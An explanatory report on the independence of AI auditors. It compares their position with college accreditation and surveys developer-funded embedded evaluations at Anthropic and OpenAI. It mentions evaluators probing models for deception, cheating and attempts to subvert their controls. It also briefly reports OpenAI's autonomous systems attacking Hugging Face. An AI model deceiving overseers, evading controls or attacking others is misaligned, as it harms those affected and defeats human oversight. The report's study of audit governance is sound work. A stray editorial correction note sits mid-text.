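# Independence of third-party AI auditors paid by the developers they assess

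## What an AI audit is and why college accreditation is the comparison

In an AI audit, an outside organisation, the auditor, checks an AI developer's models, safety practices or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The developer usually picks the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and often pays for the audit too. Customers, insurers and governments who want to rely on the conclusion therefore have to ask whether it would have been different under other arrangements.

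US colleges have had a version of this problem for decades. For its students to receive federal grants and loans, a college needs the approval of an accreditor, a private association that assesses colleges. Colleges fund the accreditors and partly govern them, so accreditation provides a long record of what happens when the assessed party pays for the assessment and helps to run it.

### What an auditor checks

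People use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The audits the paper proposes also require deep access to non-public information and apply only to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best in the world.

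Under the proposal, auditors would examine four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting critical files; information security failures, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model); and harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. In each group, the auditor would verify the company's claims, then assess the company's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

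Much of this work examines the company rather than its models. A developer may use a risky system only internally, where tests of public products won't find it. So the auditor also needs governance records, interviews with staff and some view of how the company decides that a system is safe enough. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists similar questions for an AI audit: whether the system is fit for how people will actually use it, whether its controls and performance match the claims, and whether someone with real power inside the company, who had no hand in building the system, reviews it. An audit that sets out only to substantiate claims can stop after the first two.

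### How an audit differs from in-house testing and from an evaluator's study

A developer's own staff know the system best and can see all of it. NTIA reviewed the field in 2024 and found internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation. It expected self-assessment to remain the usual starting point. But people may go easier on their own work than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Companies also often keep the results to themselves. Forcing them to publish might not help much, since staff who know that outsiders will read their assessment have a reason to probe less deeply.

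An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or studies its risks, with or without giving an overall opinion on the developer. For example, an evaluator might measure how well a model writes malicious code and report a score. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, ran them on the version it released, and acted on the results. One organisation can do both jobs. METR, best known for measuring what models can do, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. At the low levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, which is not yet feasible.

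How definite an audit's conclusion can be depends on its criteria. One group told NTIA that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, because an auditor may be liable for false assurance. That works when there is an agreed standard to audit against. Without one, the auditor weighs many factors, and readers can learn little from the conclusion unless they know the audit's scope and method.

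### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when no interest sways its judgement. A surveyor who inspects a house for a buyer might have a private deal with the estate agent to receive a fee for every completed sale. If the fee leads the surveyor to play down the damp, the surveyor is not independent in fact, even if the buyer doesn't know about the deal and sees nothing wrong.

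Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the auditor's judgement. If a referee's daughter plays for the home team, the visiting supporters would be right to ask for a different referee, even if this one calls every foul correctly.

Outsiders can check whether an assessor appears independent far more easily than whether the assessor is independent, because family ties, fees and former jobs tend to leave records, while motives can't be observed. Rules on independence therefore mostly regulate ties, so they will sometimes exclude honest assessors and miss dishonest ones.

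### How a college gains and keeps accreditation

The University of Austin, a new college in Texas, is near the start of the accreditation process. It applied to the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, one of seven accreditors that developed as regional associations of colleges, and had to show that it could meet the basic requirements for entering the process. The commission made it a candidate on 28 August 2025. According to the university's *Accreditation* page, candidates are already members of the commission. A college therefore joins the commission before the commission has finished judging it.

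Candidacy takes years. The *Candidacy and Initial Accreditation* policy of the Higher Learning Commission, another regional accreditor, sets a check after two years and a comprehensive evaluation in the fourth year, and allows an extension to a fifth. In an overview of the system that uses figures from 2015–16, the research organisation Ithaka S+R put the whole of initial accreditation at five to ten years.

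The central document in accreditation is the self-study, a report in which the college assesses itself against the accreditor's standards and explains how it plans to improve. *Review Procedures*, from CHEA, a national membership body of colleges, describes the self-study as the basis for the review that follows. Colleges may keep the self-study confidential, though many publish it after the review.

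Next comes the visit. The accreditor sends a team of peer reviewers, mostly teachers and administrators from other colleges, sometimes joined by practitioners and members of the public. They are volunteers, generally without pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024) explains. They read the self-study, talk to staff and students on campus about the questions it raises, and usually finish with an interview with the college's president or a dean. Then they write a report on strengths and weaknesses and send it to the accreditor with recommendations. (The U.S. Department of Education, in *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), proposed to drop "prescriptive site visit mandates", and the final rule, which Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reported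 to be unchanged in substance, takes effect in July 2027.)

A body separate from the reviewers decides whether to grant, refuse, renew or end accreditation, or to put the college on probation. This body is often called the commission. A college that disagrees with the decision can typically appeal. The accreditor then monitors the college through annual reports, which may cover finances, graduation rates or graduates' employment, and through special reviews when the college changes owner, opens a branch or starts teaching something very different.

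The cycle then repeats, at intervals that range from a few years to ten. The University of Maryland, which has the same accreditor as the University of Austin, has just completed a cycle. Reviewers visited in April 2026 and met students, staff, campus leaders and members of the governing board. The visit came at the end of what Bower (2026), in *A Remarkable Visit from the Middle States Commission on Higher Education*, called an eight-year process. The university announced its renewal on 29 July, in *Celebrating our reaffirmed accreditation* (2026). According to the University of Maryland's *Middle States Commission on Higher Education Reaffirms UMD Accreditation*, hundreds of people took part in open meetings and in gathering evidence for the self-study, and the next evaluation of this kind is due in 2033–34.

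### Who approves what, and why the money follows

Accreditation is one of three approvals that a college needs before its students can use federal aid. The state authorises the college to operate and handles consumer protection. The Department of Education certifies that the college can administer federal money properly. The accreditor vouches for the quality of the education. One approval does not replace another. For example, the state certificate reproduced on the University of Austin's *Student Achievement* page carries a notice that it "does not constitute accreditation". Ithaka S+R found that few states hold colleges to academic benchmarks, so judging quality is left almost entirely to the accreditor.

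In the late nineteenth century, colleges formed voluntary associations to agree on what separated a college from a high school. After the Second World War, the federal government began paying for large numbers of students and needed to know which colleges were genuine. Federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what colleges teach, and the associations already had a list of genuine colleges. Federal officials started recognising accreditors in 1952, and the Higher Education Act of 1965 tied the new student aid programmes to accreditors' approval. Recognition is now the Department's approval of an accreditor as a gatekeeper for federal student aid. Congress wrote detailed criteria for it only in 1992, after concern about fraud among for-profit schools.

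An accreditor has no legal control over a college, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*. Its power comes from the fact that a college needs accreditation for its students to receive federal aid. The Congressional Research Service puts the aid available to students in the 2023 fiscal year at about $114.1 billion. Many colleges could not survive without their share.

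### Where the comparison fits

Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food safety, aviation, penetration testing and, above all, financial auditing. Financial auditing is the obvious model, and later remedies borrow a good deal from it. But an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank balance, while college accreditors and AI auditors have no equivalent record against which to check a college's teaching or a developer's safety.

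*Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through an Historical Lens* (2026), published by Veterans Education Success, a group that campaigns for student veterans, calls education a "credence good". Economists use this term for goods whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after using them. Education qualifies because its benefits take decades to arrive and depend partly on the student. AI safety is similarly hard to judge from outside. A company that has used a model for a year without trouble does not know whether the protections against theft of the model's weights held or whether no thief tried. Buyers of credence goods rely on third-party seals of approval, and they struggle to notice when a seal means little.

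In both fields, the assessors are also private bodies doing something that governments would struggle to do themselves. Congress relied on accreditors partly because it did not want federal officials judging courses. Brundage and colleagues favour private AI auditors under public oversight, largely because they doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists. Assessed parties pay fees in both fields, although AI developers pay under individual contracts and some evaluators take no money from developers.

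College accreditation and AI auditing are less alike in where their experts come from. Colleges send their own employees to judge other colleges, whereas AI auditors are mostly separate organisations. The closest equivalent to college peer review so far is the exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. Still, few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and developers want to hire the same people.

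### Where it breaks down

The plainest difference between college accreditation and AI auditing is the number of institutions under review. In 2022–23, 5,918 institutions were eligible for federal student aid, and in March 2024 the Department recognised 37 accreditors for that purpose, a crude average of 160 colleges each. Most accreditors could lose one college's dues with little effect on their income. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. The college record therefore probably understates the financial pressure on an AI auditor. The small number of companies also affects peer review. An accreditor can usually find reviewers from a college that does not compete with the one under review, but OpenAI and Anthropic are direct rivals. A rival has a motive to find fault, but also a motive to be lenient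 if it will be reviewed next.

Colleges change slowly enough that a review every eight or ten years can make some sense. An AI developer may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to come with explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Accreditors do something roughly similar when they conduct a special review after a major change, but they have no process that works nearly that fast.

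The difference that matters most, I would argue on a reader's behalf if reports did such things, is what approval unlocks.

*(Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above. It slips into the first person, which you ruled out. The text should run on from here.)*

Colleges also depend on approval more than AI developers do. A college that loses accreditation loses federal aid, which for almost any college would be, in Ithaka S+R's phrase, a "death knell". According to Brundage and colleagues, third-party assessment of frontier AI was voluntary at the end of 2025, and only a few developers took part to any great extent. Most AI audits are still not a condition for anything else, so a developer that dislikes an auditor can do without one.

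A larger reward for passing would not be enough to fix AI audits, because it can also encourage evasion. Veterans Education Success argues that tying accreditation to federal money gave colleges a strong motive to evade a process that depends on their candour. A developer that volunteers for an audit today may want to know what is wrong, but if governments make audits a condition of doing business, some developers will want only the certificate.

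### Four weaknesses

The most familiar weakness of accreditation is that accreditors get most of their income from annual dues and review fees paid by the colleges they assess. An accreditor that expels a college therefore loses that college's payments. An AI auditor paid by a developer has the same conflict of interest, and has far fewer other clients to make up for the lost income.

Self-reporting is a less obvious problem than who pays, but it may do as much harm. A college's self-study shapes what reviewers ask during their visit, and reviewers who spend a few days on campus can miss whatever the college left out. AI auditors likewise start from documents, systems and staff that the developer has made available. Changing who pays would not fix this, because a publicly paid auditor can still be working from information the developer selected.

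Shared membership means that the assessed parties belong to the body that assesses them. Veterans Education Success reports that college executives hold most of the seats on accreditors' boards, even though accreditors claim "separate and independent" status. Developers do not generally sit on AI auditors' boards, so the comparison is weakest here. The closer parallel is auditors' personal ties to developers, through colleagues, former employers and possible future employers.

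The last item on the list is weak sanctions. A sanction is a consequence of an adverse finding, which is a conclusion that the assessed party fails a requirement or has misstated something. Accreditors can issue warnings and impose probation, but they seldom withdraw accreditation because the penalty is so severe, and almost every college wins renewal. An AI auditor usually has no approval to withdraw. It can report its findings as far as its agreement with the developer allows, or decline to work for that developer again.

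## How AI developers hire and pay outside evaluators

Before September 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested an AI developer's models shortly before release and saw little of the company itself. OpenAI had given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let each team use its own methods to test a particular capability. For GPT-5, the topics included offensive hacking, planning laboratory experiments, and whether the model would deceive the people overseeing it. Under the agreements of late 2026, some evaluators work in the developer's offices and see its training records. The developer still chooses the evaluators and, in the best-funded engagement, also pays them.

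### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. A company could promise to slow down and then carry on in private, so Amodei wanted outside evaluators in each frontier company to check that it kept its promise. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings.

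The pledge asks every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar the same day, soon after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

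Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is correct, because METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation.

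### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Six companies signed: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made four commitments:

- to have an internal team that monitors and deals with risks;
- to establish internal safety controls;
- to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work;
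- to have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord gave no dates. The companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

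Oddly, under the pledges the company hires an auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. An auditor hired in December may therefore spend the first weeks without settled criteria, or help write the criteria and then audit against them. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditor must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

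Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also leaves undefined who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her examples are sound, and in both of them the developer would have kept its promise. A firm might help to design a developer's controls and then review them. Or it might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system.

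The accord asks for "auditors or evaluators", while the December list asks for an auditor. A generous reading of the accord's wording might include an evaluator who only tests a model and never looks at the company's controls. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has already presented its agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. At least one of those four is doing work quite far from an audit.

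### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people working on Anthropic's premises and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

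METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The first results of its deeper access came out on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August report and other unpublished data for the review. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

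METR thus publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a line that Anthropic had drawn for itself. This is some evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion under this arrangement, though one case can't show whether it would publish a much more damaging one. In a companion report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

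METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. Through 2025, its stated practice was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it used free model access and computing credits from them. METR adopted this practice before it had staff inside Anthropic or OpenAI, so the practice suggests but does not confirm that neither company pays for METR's current work there.

Free computing credits are worth money because testing a frontier model can take many long runs, and an evaluator without credits would have to buy the computing time, often from the company it is testing. Unlike a fee, credits cannot be used to pay salaries, so losing them would stop a project without necessarily threatening the organisation.

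### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), test the safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to give embedded evaluators broad access, letting them observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

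Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. How much Anthropic will pay Accenture for any particular piece of work cannot be inferred from that figure.

Anthropic will, however, fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying because neither exists yet. In a pooled fund, all the assessed companies would pay into a body that none of them controls, and that body would pay the auditors. Anthropic therefore accepts the main criticism of its arrangement. No one has set a date for an alternative, so this temporary arrangement could last for years.

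The evaluation contract is also only part of the business between the two companies. Before it, Anthropic and Accenture had announced a commercial partnership under which:

- Accenture set up a dedicated practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models;
- about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude;
- tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called the company's largest deployment ever;
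- the two companies would develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments.

Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would not remove this financial interest.

In October, Anthropic published its own criteria for independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet the financial criterion because it is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees. It is less clear how it could meet the operational one, since tens of thousands of its developers work in Claude Code. Faculty's evaluators may be a small group, and Accenture may be able to switch to a competitor's tool, but outsiders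 cannot check how well Accenture separates the evaluators from the people who sell Claude.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI and its four assessors

Before it named any outside assessors, OpenAI listed four areas for them to examine in a document of 22 September, which is summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The first is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, made up of claims that evidence can test, that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception. Another area is the safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous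 help. Assessors would attack these safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work.

OpenAI expects different assessors to take different parts of the work, according to their expertise. That is sensible, since few organisations could do all of it. This arrangement also means that OpenAI decides how to divide the work, and that no single assessor sees enough to give an opinion on the company as a whole.

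On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four outside evaluators: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Their jobs differ considerably.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI and review the tests the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, safety-case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs.

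Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each team member in advance and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree to reasonable requests. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

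Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they have happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. OpenAI will supply selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, along with access to researchers who can explain them. Of the four engagements, this is the closest to an audit, because Apollo Research starts from specific claims and has to say whether the evidence supports them.

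METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample the model at different stages, read transcripts and inspect the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

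Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its researchers will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and the description supports this. Helping a developer fix its models is closer to consulting than to auditing. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may become a takeover target again.

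### How far the access falls short of an employee's

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Critics have made the same complaint about the programme as a whole. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

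An employee who has noticed a problem may well not be on the approved list of people auditors can interview, and may not want the company to know about the conversation. This makes the restriction more serious than a missing document. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents can get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people.

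OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. There is some evidence that the relationships will deepen, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

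### Who funds the evaluators

A developer's money can reach an evaluator in ways other than payment for a particular evaluation. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation, and in 2025 it received nothing from AI developers as organisations. But 38% of its revenue that year came from unconditional donations by employees of two companies whose models it may test, with 32% from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

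Few readers would know this if Transluce had not published it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tries to gather the same kind of information for the whole field. It draws on 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders.

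Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers ran 68%, or roughly 350, themselves. The rest came from a small group of outside organisations that recur across different developers' cards, and some of them had funding from the developers they help to evaluate.

The 68% figure measures how often developers cite their own work, which is a poor measure of how important that work is. A developer that cites ten of its own quick tests and one four-month outside study has an internal share of 91%, even if readers learned more from the outside study. The figure does show that people who read a system card are mostly reading the developer's account of its own tests.

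The researchers found that a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments repeatedly funded the outside evaluators. The funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. This is a weak test, because funders tend to specialise and don't award grants at random. The concern is that a few funders could together decide which evaluators survive.

The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would miss a secret payment from a developer to an evaluator, so its count of evaluators with developer funding is a minimum. Hidden funding could also make the field more or less concentrated than it appears, depending on whether the money comes from the same few funders or from new ones. The researchers started from system cards, which developers write, so the map would also miss any unflattering outside evaluation that a developer left out of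 its card.

Some interests would stay hidden even if every grant were public. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that in turn fund evaluators. A list of the evaluator's donors would include the charity but not the investor's shares. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the conditions that independent evaluations should meet, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a committed critic who built the funding chart with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so its individual links need checking. Even if some are wrong, a donor can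 still profit from a developer's success without the developer ever paying the evaluator.

### The engagements compared

| Developer and evaluator | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | No fee under METR's practice through 2025; current terms unconfirmed | Employee-like, for a team of six | "Ongoing", under Amodei's pledge |
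| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as planned | Investment planned over five years |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
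| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Four months |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | No fee under METR's practice through 2025; current terms unconfirmed | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Internal workings of models, for monitoring and debugging training | Unconfirmed |

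## How payment and selection by the developer can bias a report

A developer can get a lenient report without bribing the auditor. It can hire an auditor that tends to be lenient, ask narrow questions, pay well, or wait until it has read this year's findings to decide on next year's contract. It may do any of these for ordinary commercial reasons, without ever thinking of them as pressure.

A developer that hires its own auditor chooses the auditor, sets the scope, sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. People often call all this "the payment problem", but the four powers can be separated. For example, a government could appoint the auditor while the developer pays. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and treated scope, selection and compensation as matters that each system settles in its own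 way.

### Four powers

Suppose three equally skilled auditors bid for a job but differ, as examiners do, in how much evidence they require before they call something a failure. If the developer picks the one that requires the most, the report will probably be milder than the average of the reports the three would have written, even though the winner writes exactly what it believes. An investigator would find no signs of corruption at the winning firm, because the bias came from the developer's choice of auditor before the audit began.

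A developer can bias a report by limiting what the auditor is hired to examine. An auditor hired only to confirm that the developer ran its promised tests for cyberattack skills can do so truthfully and never mention what the developer did about the results. A developer that controls publication can also leave out findings after the audit is done. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting company ORCAA's audit for HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, as a case where HireVue's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the findings.

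Developers sometimes want alarming results rather than reassuring ones. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that an alarming finding about a model's abilities also advertises the model, and that developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in their system cards. An auditor that wants to please the developer might therefore exaggerate the model's abilities while judging the company's safeguards too leniently.

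A fee can be too low or too high. If it covers three weeks of work, the auditor will probably stop after three weeks. Accounting firms sometimes bid low on purpose ("low-balling") to win a client they can later charge higher fees or sell other services. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with a client, along with studies that suggest the opposite. A generous fee pays for a thorough audit, but it also gives the auditor more to lose if the developer is unhappy with the report.

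A developer can decide whether to renew an auditor's contract after seeing its findings. Moore and colleagues review research that found companies change auditors more often after a critical report. An auditor whose contract is due to end soon can therefore foresee that criticism may lose it the renewal, even if the developer makes no threat.

Current proposals for licensing AI auditors would leave most of these sources of bias in place. Governments would designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as qualified to assess AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two examples: the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House that would make the largest developers retain licensed IVOs, and a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. In both, developers would typically select and pay the IVO. Licensing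 limits which IVOs a developer can hire, but the developer still chooses among them and can choose a different one for the next assessment.

### What an honest report can cost

A little arithmetic shows how large the pressure might be. Let *q* be the chance that an adverse report costs the auditor the client, *F* the yearly fee, and *T* the number of years of work the auditor could otherwise expect. An adverse report then costs the auditor, on average, *q × F × T*. A false clean report has a cost too. If *p* is the chance that someone exposes it and *L* is what the auditor loses in that case, the average cost is *p × L*. As far as money goes, honesty pays only if

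*p × L > q × F × T*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an adverse report has a 50% chance of ending the auditor's relationship with the developer (*q* = 0.5), the fee is $4 million a year, and the auditor hopes for five more years of work. The expected loss from an adverse report is then 0.5 × $4 million × 5 = $10 million. If outsiders would expose a false clean report one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), exposure would have to cost the auditor $100 million for the expected loss from a false clean report to be as large.

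The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the invented example | Expected cost of an adverse report | Loss from exposure needed to balance it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million |
| Only a quarter of the fee is profit, and the staff can move to other work | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| The chance of exposure is 2% instead of 10% | $10 million | $500 million |
| The auditor would also lose $20 million a year in other business with the developer | $60 million | $600 million |

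The last row is closest to Accenture's position at Anthropic. The row on exposure probably matters most for AI in general, because a false statement about a safeguard may never be discovered if nobody attacks the safeguard.

Each of the four powers affects a different part of the sum. The fee is *F*, and control over renewal creates *T*. A free choice among rival auditors raises *q*, because the developer can leave more easily. A narrow scope lowers *p*, because an accurate report that covers little is hard to expose as false.

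*L* is also capped at what the auditor is worth. An auditor worth $30 million cannot lose $100 million, however large the fine or court judgment. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, its owners' expected loss is at most $3 million, well below the $10 million on the other side. Small specialist auditors, which make up much of the AI auditing field, are the most likely to reach this cap.

The model leaves out several factors. It does not discount future income. It treats a report as either adverse or clean, though most softening probably happens in the wording, as when a "failure" becomes an "area for improvement". It treats a firm as one person, although a partner whose career depends on a single client may have far more at stake than the firm does. It omits other clients an auditor might win through a reputation for toughness, which would offset part of the loss. It also omits conscience.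 Plenty of auditors would refuse to sign something they knew to be false without first calculating how much money they would lose.

Conscience helps only if the auditor knows that the report is wrong.

### Bias the auditor does not notice

Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors, and that the usual process is "moral seduction", a slow build-up of pressures that slants professionals' conclusions without their noticing. Someone with a stake in a conclusion looks harder at the evidence against it than at the evidence for it, and sincerely thinks the result is fair. Audits make this easier because auditors mostly approve or reject what the client has prepared, and people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves.

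The bias can also grow from year to year. In Moore and colleagues' illustration, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. The same could happen to an AI auditor that accepts one weak argument that a safeguard is good enough.

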